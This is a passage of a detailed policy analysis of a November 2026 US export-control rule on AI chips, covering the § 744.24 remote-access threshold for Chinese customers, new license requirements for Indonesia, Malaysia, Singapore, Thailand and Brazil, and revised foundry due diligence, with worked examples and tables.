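The control uses the arms-embargo list to identify restricted customers. The data center can be in Norway, Japan or Brazil, and its owner can come from any country. Megaspeed, for example, had a Singaporean owner on paper, which mattered under the older controls, but under § 744.24 the relevant fact would have been that Chinese companies were renting its chips. Some press coverage got the geography wrong, including the summary line of Johnson's article, which places the restricted data centers in arms-embargoed countries. Those countries already needed licenses for advanced chips.

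The license requirement applies to the whole data center. Once a site provides Chinese customers with more computing power than the threshold, a seller who knows this needs a license for any advanced chip going there, even one that a German bank will use. An operator that takes on one large Chinese customer without a license therefore risks its supply of chips for all its other customers. This risk gives the control much of its force, because cloud companies have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

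The control does not appear to cover data centers in the United States. A sale from NVIDIA to a company in Virginia is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which takes place within a foreign country, so § 744.24 does not apply to it. BIS describes the restrictions as covering "overseas data centers". A Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia unless another provision prevented it. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

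### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Chinese customers can therefore rent 757 of them at one data center, for a total of 11,984,824 TPP, but a 758th would exceed the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach it. NVIDIA's GB200 racks hold 72 chips, each able to perform about 10,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers without the sparsity shortcut. Multiplying that by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 40,000 per chip. The chips in the newer GB300 racks reach about 15,000 trillion operations per second, or 60,000 TPP.

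| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Most full servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers of 8 |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 2 racks of 72 |

The difference between the two kinds of rack comes from the TPP formula, which counts only a chip's highest score. Both chips score about 40,000 at 8 bits, a precision that developers also use for training. The GB300 scores higher only at 4 bits, which developers use mostly for running finished models. A Chinese customer that wants to train a model can therefore rent twice as many racks of the older chip, even though the newer one has little advantage for training at 8 bits.

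The threshold is low compared with what the largest developers use. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained V3, its December 2024 model, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 757 of those chips. The threshold therefore rules out a frontier training run at a single site, but still allows companies to train a capable model and do a great deal of research.

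TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. The drawback is that a Chinese company can do far more computing under the threshold if it can spread the work over a longer rental. Renting 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, even though it provides 36 times as much computing as renting 1,000 for a week, which exceeds it. BIS probably chose this measure because operators already know the TPP of their chips, whereas tracking total computation would require them to meter every customer.

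The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives descriptions of the control that differ on whether to add customers together. One passage says it covers access for "an entity" from a listed country, while another says it covers data centers that supply "companies" from those countries. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster describes the control in terms of aggregate TPP supplied to companies, which fits the stricter reading. An operator that wants to be safe will add up the TPP it supplies to all its Chinese customers.

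It is also unclear how the control treats a company that sells access to a finished AI model. A Chinese firm that sends questions to a model hosted in Norway does not control any chips, but the operator still runs computations for it. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, and the control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. On a broad reading, heavy use of a hosted model by Chinese customers could count toward the threshold. A narrower reading would count only customers who rent the machines, because those who use a hosted model are buying answers.

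### Linked data centers

BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the control simply by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection can be enough to link them. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider keeping the computing power they rent to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

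This could affect large cloud companies more than small ones. Large cloud companies sell the ability to move work between sites, among other services, so a large company's network could count as one facility spread over several countries. A small company with one building in each of two countries and no shared system would have two separate allowances.

A hypothetical Norwegian company shows how the terms work together. It owns 10,000 H100s in Oslo and wants to buy 2,000 more for a German carmaker. It also rents 450 chips to the Dutch subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer and 250 to a drug company in Shenzhen. Norway is not subject to a destination control on these chips, so only § 744.24 matters.

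| Situation | TPP for Chinese customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chips in Oslo, as above | 11,082,400 | No |
| The AI developer takes 100 more in Oslo | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| It takes the 100 at a separate site in Bergen | 11,082,400 in Oslo and 1,583,200 in Bergen | No |
| It takes them in Bergen, and the sites are linked | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| A Chinese shopping app also rents 3,000 chips in Oslo to recommend products | 11,082,400, if the exception described below removes these chips from the count | Probably not |

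In the second and fourth rows, the operator needs a license before it gives the developer the extra chips. A seller that knows about the arrangement also needs a license to deliver the 2,000 chips for the German carmaker. The total size of the Oslo site makes no difference. A data center with 1,000 chips that rents 800 of them to Chinese customers is over the threshold, while one with 100,000 chips that rents them 700 is not.

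### Knowledge and due diligence

The license requirement depends on what the exporter, reexporter or transferor knows at the time of its own transaction. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. A Taiwanese company that sells servers to the Norwegian operator in good faith doesn't break the rule if the operator finds a large Chinese customer a year later. At that point, the operator is responsible.

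The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in D:5 or Macau owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This requirement is broader than the headquarters test. A Swiss company with a Chinese investor holding 30 percent of its shares does not normally count toward the threshold, because its headquarters and parent are Swiss. But the data center must still find out about the investor, partly because a minority shareholder may control the company in practice.

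Resellers make it harder to identify who is using the chips. If a Norwegian operator rents 2,000 chips to a Swiss company that then rents them to a developer in Beijing, the developer has indirect access to the data center and the control applies. The operator may have a contract only with the Swiss company. It can require that company to disclose its customers but may be unable to check the answer, and the server manufacturer is one step further from the developer.

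Complying could take considerable effort even for a company with no Chinese business. A seller has to ask each buyer who its customers are, and the buyer may regard that information as a commercial secret and may also supply the seller's competitors. Large cloud companies already screen customers for sanctions, but small data centers and local server distributors will often have to set up such checks from scratch.

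The rule also limits the *de minimis* exemption, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled US content makes up only a small share of its value. Companies cannot rely on this exemption for § 744.24 when they know of a prohibited use. If a German company installs American-made chips in a prefabricated data center and sells the whole building as one product, with its generators and cooling equipment, the chips remain subject to the control however small their share of the price. This probably matters little for ordinary AI servers, in which the chips account for most of the cost, but it prevents companies from avoiding the control by packaging chips with expensive equipment.

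### When a data center changes its customers

Most of the chips that Chinese companies could rent in November 2026 were already in place, so a control on new shipments alone would have taken years to have much effect. BIS therefore used the part of the EAR under which a change in an item's use can count as an in-country transfer. If a data center starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers, the operator needs a license for the chips it already has. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export, such as one that bought its chips second-hand.

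This control is the closest BIS comes to regulating the rental itself. The operator needs the US government's permission to rent to the new customer, even though it still owns the chips and has not moved them. Wiley concludes in its alert that the rule "materially narrows" what remains of the older position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The 2009 opinion still protects rentals below the threshold and rentals to customers from other countries.

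Data centers that were already over the threshold when BIS published the rule are treated differently, because their use of the chips has not changed. To continue the service, they must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027. If they continue without a license, they will "face future export restrictions".

This penalty is unusual because BIS threatened to restrict what the operator could receive later, rather than writing that continuing the service would violate the EAR. This is probably because BIS needs a transaction to regulate, and an operator that keeps the same chips and customers may not have made one. The threat can still be serious, since a data center that cannot buy new chips or replace broken ones will gradually lose its business. BIS can also put the operator on the Entity List without showing that the operator broke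 a rule.

BIS accepts comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, less than a month before the licenses are due. A company that thinks the threshold is too low, or that cannot tell whether its sites are linked, will have to apply before it knows whether BIS will change the terms. The grace period seems to cover only the existing service. New chips bound for the same data center need a license immediately if the seller knows about the Chinese customers, except for some shipments that were already on their way.

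### The exception for recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS said these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as training or running advanced models. It linked advanced models to weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

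The exemption covers a large and mostly harmless business. A Chinese shopping app with customers in Europe, for example, needs computing power near them, and its product recommendations are unlikely to help the Chinese military. Without the exemption, operators would have had to apply for licenses to serve many such companies, and BIS would have had to review the applications.

It is hard for an operator to tell whether a customer is developing language models or running recommender systems, because the same chips can be used for either. A large internet company may do both, and the operator may see only that the company has rented 3,000 chips. Some differences are visible from outside, since training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while a recommender system answers short requests whose number varies with the time of day. But recommender systems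 also need training, and an operator that promises its customers privacy may not monitor their work closely enough to notice the differences.

If the customer switches its chips from recommendations to a language model, the operator needs a license. Whether the operator has broken the rule depends on what it knew. A written promise from the customer offers some protection, but less if the operator ignores signs that the promise is false.

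### Case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review license applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. Its press release described the aim as "further aligning" the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, but the alignment is only partial. For example, selling one H100 to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary requires a license, which BIS normally refuses. The subsidiary can rent 700 H100s from someone else without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. If it rents 7,000, the operator needs a license, and BIS will review the application case by case.

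There are reasons to treat renting chips more leniently than selling them. The operator keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer that breaks the terms, whereas BIS has little influence over a server once it is in China. Rentals also bring in money for American chipmakers and cloud companies. But a Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model when the lease ends. If BIS's main concern is what Chinese companies can build, ownership of the chips should matter much less than it does under the present rules.

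BIS had some experience with such cases before November, because its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) required applicants to list remote users with ties to China and certain other countries. BIS could attach a similar condition to licenses under § 744.24. A licensed operator would then have to report regularly on its Chinese customers, and BIS would learn more about the rental market than it would have under an outright ban.

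### The dispute over past rentals

The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. If an exporter supplied the chips without a required license, it may face penalties, and General Prohibition 10 could forbid the data center to keep using or servicing them.

BIS's summary of existing law suggests how it could argue that some past rentals involved a violation. The older requirement, from 2023, covers exports of advanced chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. Suppose a seller delivered 5,000 chips to a Malaysian company that had built a data center for a single Chinese developer. BIS could argue that the chips were for the developer all along, even though the Malaysian company owned them. The 2009 opinion would not be a complete answer to this argument,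 because it dealt with supplying computing power, not with the earlier shipment of the hardware.

The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to Chinese customers. BIS had maintained since 2009 that renting was not subject to the EAR. Wiley's alert states that before the new rule, American export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where the hardware would have needed a license. BIS also assumed this in its May 2025 policy statement, whose narrow warning about weapons and military intelligence would have made little sense if every shipment for a Chinese tenant already needed a license.

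The new rule itself counts against the claim that all rentals of computing power to Chinese companies were already illegal. BIS created a new control for data centers with Chinese customers, set a threshold below which it does not apply, and gave existing providers 90 days to get a license. If BIS had thought all such rentals were already illegal, it would not have needed the control and would have had little reason to let them continue during that period.

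The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers does not fully protect operators either, because BIS limited its concession on chips already in use to operators "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". If BIS now regards some past rentals as inconsistent with the EAR, the operators that most need the concession could lose it. But BIS would have difficulty punishing a company for relying on the agency's published opinions, so the most exposed cases are probably those in which someone set up a data center for one Chinese customer and hid that from the seller.

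### Ways around the threshold

The easiest way to avoid the control may be to rent from several companies. The threshold applies to each data center or linked group, and there is no limit on the total a customer can rent. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators in ten countries. It would have 7,000 chips, with a combined TPP more than nine times the threshold, and none of the operators would need a license.

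Ten separate clusters are less useful than one large one for training a single model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are far slower than those inside a building. If the developer connected the sites itself, BIS might also consider them linked, though the operators would not necessarily know about the connection. But much AI work doesn't need one large cluster. Developers run many small experiments, and a company serving a finished model to the public can run separate copies in separate places. The control is therefore better suited to preventing a large training run than to limiting a developer's total computing power.

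A customer can also conceal who owns it. A new company in Dubai or Singapore with a local director does not look Chinese, and its ultimate parent may be hidden behind several other companies. The duty to look for indirect ownership addresses this and gives BIS a stronger case against an operator that did not ask, but it is less effective against careful deception. Singapore's authorities could not establish to the criminal standard how large a role Alice Huang had played in Megaspeed, even though they had investigative powers that a cloud company lacks.

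*New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole. The rule does close the largest one, which let Chinese companies openly rent any quantity of advanced chips abroad. The remaining ways to get access require more work, more suppliers or some dishonesty, and they become less practical as the amount of computing power increases.

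### Enforcing the control

Inspectors can check for smuggled chips by visiting a data center and counting its servers, because a missing server is evidence of a problem. Counting does not detect an illegal rental, because the servers stay where they should be. To prove a violation of § 744.24, BIS has to establish which company used the chips, who owned it, how much computing power it had and what the exporter or operator knew. Most of the evidence is in contracts and computer logs held by private companies outside the United States.

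BIS can partly compensate for this through the market for new chips. An operator with doubtful customers may be beyond the reach of an American court, but it still wants the next generation of NVIDIA hardware. Its suppliers have to ask about its customers before each sale, and they risk penalties if they ignore the answers. This works best on growing companies, and has less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants and expects to sell the business in a few years.

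The Bureau of Industry and Security also put pressure on governments, writing that the Commerce Department would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider consequences including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be placed on the Entity List or temporarily barred from receiving American exports.

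These threats give a government such as Malaysia's a reason to inspect data centers that BIS cannot easily visit. But the government must guess what Washington will accept, because BIS did not define toleration. From outside, a country where one company deceived everyone might look much like one whose officials chose not to investigate. If BIS punished both, it would restrict many companies that had followed the rules.

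### Reactions in Congress, industry and Beijing

Moolenaar, the House panel chair who had praised the May guidance, welcomed the rule on the day it appeared. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." The second remark describes the policy on selling the newest chips to China reasonably well, but it fits this rule less well, because the rule lets Chinese companies rent several racks of those chips without a license and apply to rent more.

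Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act can argue that a statute is still necessary. BIS issued § 744.24 without prior public comment, and a later administration could remove it just as quickly. The Act would give BIS firmer authority, but BIS would still have to decide how much remote access to restrict, and that access would be just as hard to detect.

BIS can still change details of the rule that matter a great deal to cloud companies. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for industry comments. A higher threshold would spare smaller operators and many ordinary Chinese businesses, but it would also let a developer rent a larger cluster from each supplier, which would weaken the control where it currently works best. A clearer definition of linked data centers would have a much smaller downside for BIS. It would let operators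 separate their Chinese customers with some confidence and give investigators a plainer test to apply.

On November 17, before the rule had formally taken effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In 2025, Beijing had threatened legal action against firms that followed the American guidance on Huawei's chips. A similar threat over § 744.24 would make data center operators with business in China choose between risking their access to American chips by keeping a large Chinese customer and risking legal action in China by turning it away.

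## New license requirements for five countries and for chip designers

Under § 744.24, a seller needs a license only if it knows enough about a data center's Chinese customers. Since November 19, the November 2026 rule has also required a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of what the seller knows or how reputable the buyer is, unless the buyer is American. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in these and other restricted countries to have their chips manufactured. With both changes, BIS is trying to catch companies that appear local but act for someone in China.

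### What needs a license

The requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A server needs a license if it comes to Malaysia from a factory in Taiwan or second-hand from Japan, or if one Malaysian company sells it to another. Related software and technology also need licenses, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS added the five countries to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). That paragraph had contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the more powerful chips, classified under 3A090.a, and servers containing them. The less powerful chips, under 3A090.b, had a separate list of countries, so the new requirement probably doesn't apply to them.

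BIS will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). In 2023, BIS set a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates. If it has kept that policy, a Malaysian buyer now has less assurance of approval than an Emirati one.

Small orders also need a license, because BIS deleted License Exception LPP in the same rule. A Brazilian university that wants one server with eight H100s has to wait for a license, just like a cloud company ordering a thousand servers.

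The requirement depends on where the chips go, not on who owns the buyer. A Malaysian company can receive H100s at a data center in Japan without a license. Servers that only change planes in Singapore on their way to Germany don't need one either, because the EAR treats that shipment as an export to Germany. But if a Singapore distributor takes delivery and then looks for a customer, the seller needs a license for Singapore.

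### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives the goods) or the end user (the party that uses them) is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The exclusion has no size limit.

To qualify for the exclusion, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report to BIS under the new § 743.10. A seller that fails to file may have made an unlicensed export. The closest existing model is § 743.9, which requires chip factories to report on certain customers within a month after each quarter ends. Sellers' deadlines are set by § 743.10 and may differ from those in § 743.9.

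Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian-owned rival each order 250 servers for data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Each server holds eight H100s, so each order comes to 2,000 chips and 31,664,000 TPP. For the American company, the seller checks where the company has its headquarters, ships the servers and files its report. For the Malaysian company, the seller has to apply to BIS first and can't promise when, or whether, the servers will arrive. A customer in Kuala Lumpur that needs computing power next quarter therefore has a reason to sign with the American company.

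Other buyers of the same 250 servers would fare as follows.

| Buyer | License needed for Malaysia? |
|---|---|
| Local subsidiary of an American cloud company | No, but the seller reports |
| Malaysian-owned cloud company | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Japanese cloud company | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Malaysian cloud company with an American ultimate parent | No, but the seller reports |
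| Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba | Yes, and BIS normally refuses |

The Japanese company could receive the servers in Osaka without a license. In Johor it would need one, as the local company would, because the exclusion covers only companies headquartered in the United States, not those headquartered in allied countries.

The exclusion also doesn't transfer with the hardware. If the American company later sells 50 of its servers to the Malaysian one, the sale needs a license because it is an in-country transfer. Renting them out doesn't require a license, so the local company could end up renting servers from its American competitor or reselling its services. The remote-access control still applies to both companies.

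It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a Malaysian company buys the servers and rents all of them to an American tenant. The tenant uses the chips in the ordinary sense, and the exclusion could cover the sale if BIS accepts it as the end user. The sale needs a license if BIS looks instead at who operates the servers. Local builders will want BIS to settle this, because an American tenant might otherwise insist on owning the servers itself.

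### The evidence of diversion

The rule's summary says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and its background section calls the risk "unacceptable". The second description is a judgment about how much risk to tolerate, not only a comparison with other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't explain how it had measured the risk in either case. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence.

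Public evidence is strongest for Singapore. It includes the Megaspeed affair, the server fraud case and the prime minister's acknowledgment that chips passed through the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had shown signs of concern earlier. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) mentions that the bureau was adding two entities in Singapore and 14 in China to the Entity List in a companion measure on chip factories.

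Malaysia was the destination in the Singapore fraud case and saw the surge in chip shipments, though those shipments may have been for ordinary construction. EconoTimes reported that Malaysia's trade ministry has also been checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix later left the country lawfully. Malaysia's own government thought this worth investigating, but an open inquiry doesn't show that anyone smuggled chips.

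There is less public evidence about Thailand. BIS had included it in the unissued draft of July 2025, and some of the companies BIS put on the Entity List four days after the new rule took effect are there. The draft didn't include Indonesia or Brazil, and none of those companies are in either country. BIS may have evidence that it can't publish, since the reporting on Megaspeed relied partly on US intelligence sources, but outsiders can't test that.

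BIS could defend Indonesia's inclusion as prevention. Once exports to Malaysia and Singapore need licenses, a smuggler has a reason to move to the next country with large data centers and no license requirement. But this argument applies about as well to other countries that BIS left out, such as the Philippines and India. It also does little to explain the inclusion of Brazil, which is far from the smuggling routes in the press reports.

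### Objections to the list and the exclusion

The charge that the list is arbitrary is mostly wrong about Singapore and Malaysia, partly fair about Thailand and Indonesia, and fair about Brazil until BIS gives a reason. If BIS published its reasons, governments could also more easily fix the problems it saw.

Bureaucracy Times also raises the question of whether to address diversion with more licensing or better enforcement of existing rules. Smuggling chips to China was illegal long before November. But on paper Megaspeed needed no license, so BIS would have had to suspect the company first and then investigate from abroad. With a license requirement, the buyer or its supplier has to apply to BIS before the shipment, explain who will use the chips, and risk punishment for lying. This helps in cases like Megaspeed's if BIS has enough staff to read the applications skeptically, but it imposes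 the same delay on every honest buyer.

The exclusion favors American companies. The strongest security argument for it is that American courts can reach the parent company, its managers and its records, so BIS has much more power over an American operator in Johor than over a local one. A large American cloud company would also lose far more from a smuggling case than it could earn from the smuggling.

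That reasoning supports lighter treatment for American companies, but it doesn't explain the treatment of companies from other countries. A Japanese or German cloud company with a clean record also depends on future supplies of American chips, and its government cooperates with the United States on export controls. BIS could have excluded such companies and asked them for the same reports. The unissued draft of 2025 would at least have given companies from a few dozen friendly countries some months in which they didn't need a license.

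The location of a company's headquarters is also weak evidence of how well a particular warehouse guards its servers. Because of the exclusion, a smuggler who used to need a Singaporean owner on paper now needs an American parent on paper, and the seller has to judge whether the headquarters is real. The reports should help BIS notice when an unfamiliar American company suddenly buys thousands of chips for Malaysia, but only after the sale.

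Commercial policy probably influenced the choice. The exclusion favors American operators, much like the policy Lutnick described to Congress in 2025, but requires no negotiation. In its press release on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also restated the aim of promoting American technology worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes."

### Adding countries and punishing evasion

The secretary of commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The commerce secretary doesn't need that official's consent, and can also decline to add a country that colleagues want listed. BIS's summary of the rule describes how a country is added to the list but not how one is removed.

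BIS could already add countries quickly, so the power mainly changes what companies elsewhere expect. Someone planning a data center in Manila has to consider that the Philippines could become the sixth country covered before the servers arrive. An American cloud company faces less of this risk, assuming the exclusion would also cover new countries, and this gives it another advantage in competing for a site or a loan.

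BIS's threats against countries that "tolerate evasion" are separate from this power and apply to governments everywhere. A threat of new license requirements matters to a country that has none, but the five already have them, so the heavier threats for them are import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

A lower status could affect trade in many goods besides chips, because the Country Groups determine which license exceptions an exporter can use. Import restrictions would go further. A Malaysian glove factory, for example, could lose its American customers because of what a server company did in another state. BIS can't impose import restrictions through the EAR, which governs exports, so the administration would have to use trade law. That would take longer, but a government whose economy depends on exports to the United States is unlikely to ignore the threat.

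### Reactions in the five countries

EconoTimes reported that Singapore's digital development and trade ministries were reviewing the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities. They were also looking for ways to give Singapore companies and other legitimate businesses "trusted access" to advanced chips. Neither ministry is quoted as disputing the diversion risk. Singapore seems to want an arrangement for companies it can vouch for, which BIS could provide through licenses.

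Malaysia's trade ministry pointed to its own controls. Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export high-performance American AI chips from the country or move them through it. The new American license covers chips entering Malaysia. This requirement would add less if Malaysia enforced its permits reliably, but the Speedmatrix inquiry suggests that officials were still finding out after the fact where some chips had gone.

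EconoTimes carried no response from Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or from data center operators in any of the five countries. It quoted Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale of the consultancy APAC Advisors, who wrote that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to take part in both the American and Chinese technology ecosystems. It also quoted Greg Poling of CSIS, who expected the choice between the two to become "progressively harder" until companies had to decide.

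The rule doesn't require that decision yet. As EconoTimes observes, it appears to set tests for particular shipments and uses, and a Malaysian operator may keep Chinese customers below the rental threshold. But the operator now has to apply for a license for each new delivery of chips, and BIS can ask about those customers every time. Many operators will probably decide that keeping Chinese customers isn't worth having to answer those questions.

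### How the foundry due diligence rule works

Controls on finished servers don't stop a Chinese company from having its own AI chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. Most chip designers own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC or Samsung. The foundry makes the dies (the bare pieces of silicon), and a packaging company then encloses one or more of them in a finished chip. The foundry has to determine whether the finished chip will fall under 3A090, and it may have to rely entirely on what the designer tells it.

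The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in January 2025 that that was not enough because contracts could stop a foundry from examining the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order dies that looked modest and have another company package them into something more powerful. BIS had already told foundries to look more closely at products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds.

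The foundry due diligence rule therefore reversed the starting assumption. BIS presumes that a logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centers if a foundry made it with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. Foundries also use those processes to make chips for phones and cars, so the presumption covers many harmless chips. It applies when a foundry or packaging company ships the chip, but not once the chip is inside a computer with its own classification.

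The rule gave the maker three ways to overcome the presumption:

- Designer status. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers or counts as an authorized one.
- Foundry attestation. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside D:5 and Macau, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- Packager attestation. A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

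For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. Authorized designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of countries that cooperate on export controls. They can't be located in Country Group D:5 or Macau or have a parent company there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS each quarter under § 743.9.

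Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have kept it only if it applied for approval, and only for 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

Small designers elsewhere relied on the two attestations. BIS's list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. BIS had vetted individual companies in two of the five countries less than two years before it called the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The two judgments are compatible, since a trustworthy company can operate in a risky country, but they show that BIS can distinguish between companies.

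### What BIS removed

Under the November 2026 rule, a foundry or approved packager can no longer use its own attestation if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five new countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, Electronic Times, South Korea). In those cases, the only remaining option is to rely on the designer's status.

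According to 이, the new license requirements are meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the transistor limit. TSMC processors have previously reached Huawei through a front company.

The transistor count was also a rough test. BIS estimates it by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. For example, a data center chip of 270 square millimeters with a TPP of 1,600 has a performance density of 1,600 ÷ 270, or about 5.93, which is just enough for 3A090.a. If the process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter, the chip has only 27 billion, so a foundry could truthfully attest that it was below the limit. The chip would still legally belong in 3A090.a, but the foundry would have had little reason to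 check. BIS had called such a case very unlikely, which is probably true for honest designers.

### One chip under the old and new tests

A startup in Singapore with no Chinese owners designs a chip for security cameras, and Samsung makes it in South Korea with a 7-nanometer process. The die measures 120 square millimeters and has 100 million transistors per square millimeter, for a total of 12 billion transistors. The chip's TPP is 400, far below any threshold. The startup wants the chips delivered to Singapore.

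Under the January 2025 test, BIS presumes this is a data center chip because of the process used to make it. The startup isn't an approved designer, and it can't be an authorized one because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5. So Samsung packages the chip itself and attests that it has 12 billion transistors. That overcomes the presumption, and the chip goes to Singapore without a license.

Since November 19, Samsung's attestation that the startup's camera chip has 12 billion transistors no longer counts. Nobody disputes the number, but Samsung must treat the chip like an H100, which needs a license for export to Singapore. The startup can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to make it an approved designer. In April 2026, BIS expected its later deadline to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, but it made that estimate before designers in the five countries lost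 their other options.

For the same chip from other designers, the results differ.

| Designer | Test of January 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore startup | Either attestation was enough | Approved status or a license |
| Singapore company with a Chinese parent | Either attestation was enough | A license, since BIS bars it from approved status |
| South Korean startup | Authorized status or either attestation | No change |
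| MediaTek | Approved status | No change |

The repeal of the worldwide license requirement gives the startup one more option. If it sells its cameras in Europe and has Samsung send the chips straight to a factory in Germany, the destination doesn't trigger a license requirement. But one of the disguised companies BIS is worried about could also take delivery in Germany and smuggle the chips onward, provided nobody at the foundry suspects who owns the company.

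Sending the camera chip's die to Malaysia for packaging is harder because the startup would need a license. License Exception ACM covers many such movements, but since January 2025 it has covered 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized designer designed them, and the startup is neither.

The effect on designers in China could be much larger. Under the old test, a Chinese company could have a phone processor made in Taiwan if the foundry or an approved packager attested to its transistor count. According to 이, this is no longer possible. A Chinese designer can't become approved or authorized, so every chip it orders on a modern process counts as a data center chip, and BIS normally refuses licenses to send those to China from Taiwan. If applied literally, the rule would cut Chinese companies off from the best foundries for phone and car chips as well as AI chips. BIS described the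 change more mildly, as giving the government "critical oversight" of such companies, and it could approve licenses for clearly harmless chips. Until BIS has decided some applications, foundries and their Chinese customers can't know which description is more accurate.

이 expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, six of which are on BIS's approved list. They lose the ability to clear chips for small designers in the affected countries. The damage depends on where those customers want their chips, because a Korean packager can still receive dies from a Korean foundry without a license. Its attestation may become more useful to other customers after December 31, when designers in allied countries lose their authorized status if they haven't applied for approval. A startup in Seoul that hasn't applied by then can still rely on the packager's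 attestation, but one in Singapore can't.

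## The two regimes compared, and the label "AI Diffusion 2.0"

Whether BIS has loosened or tightened its controls depends on the transaction. The November 2026 rule can prevent a startup in Singapore from getting a harmless camera chip, but it may barely affect a cloud company in Poland. It therefore helps to compare how the two regimes treat the same orders.

Every transaction in the table takes place in December 2026, and the middle column assumes that BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule as written. The chips are H100s, except in the Japanese case, where they are GB300s. Only the Singapore subsidiary has a Chinese parent. Nobody else has used any of the national quotas yet.

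| Transaction | AI Diffusion Rule as written | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
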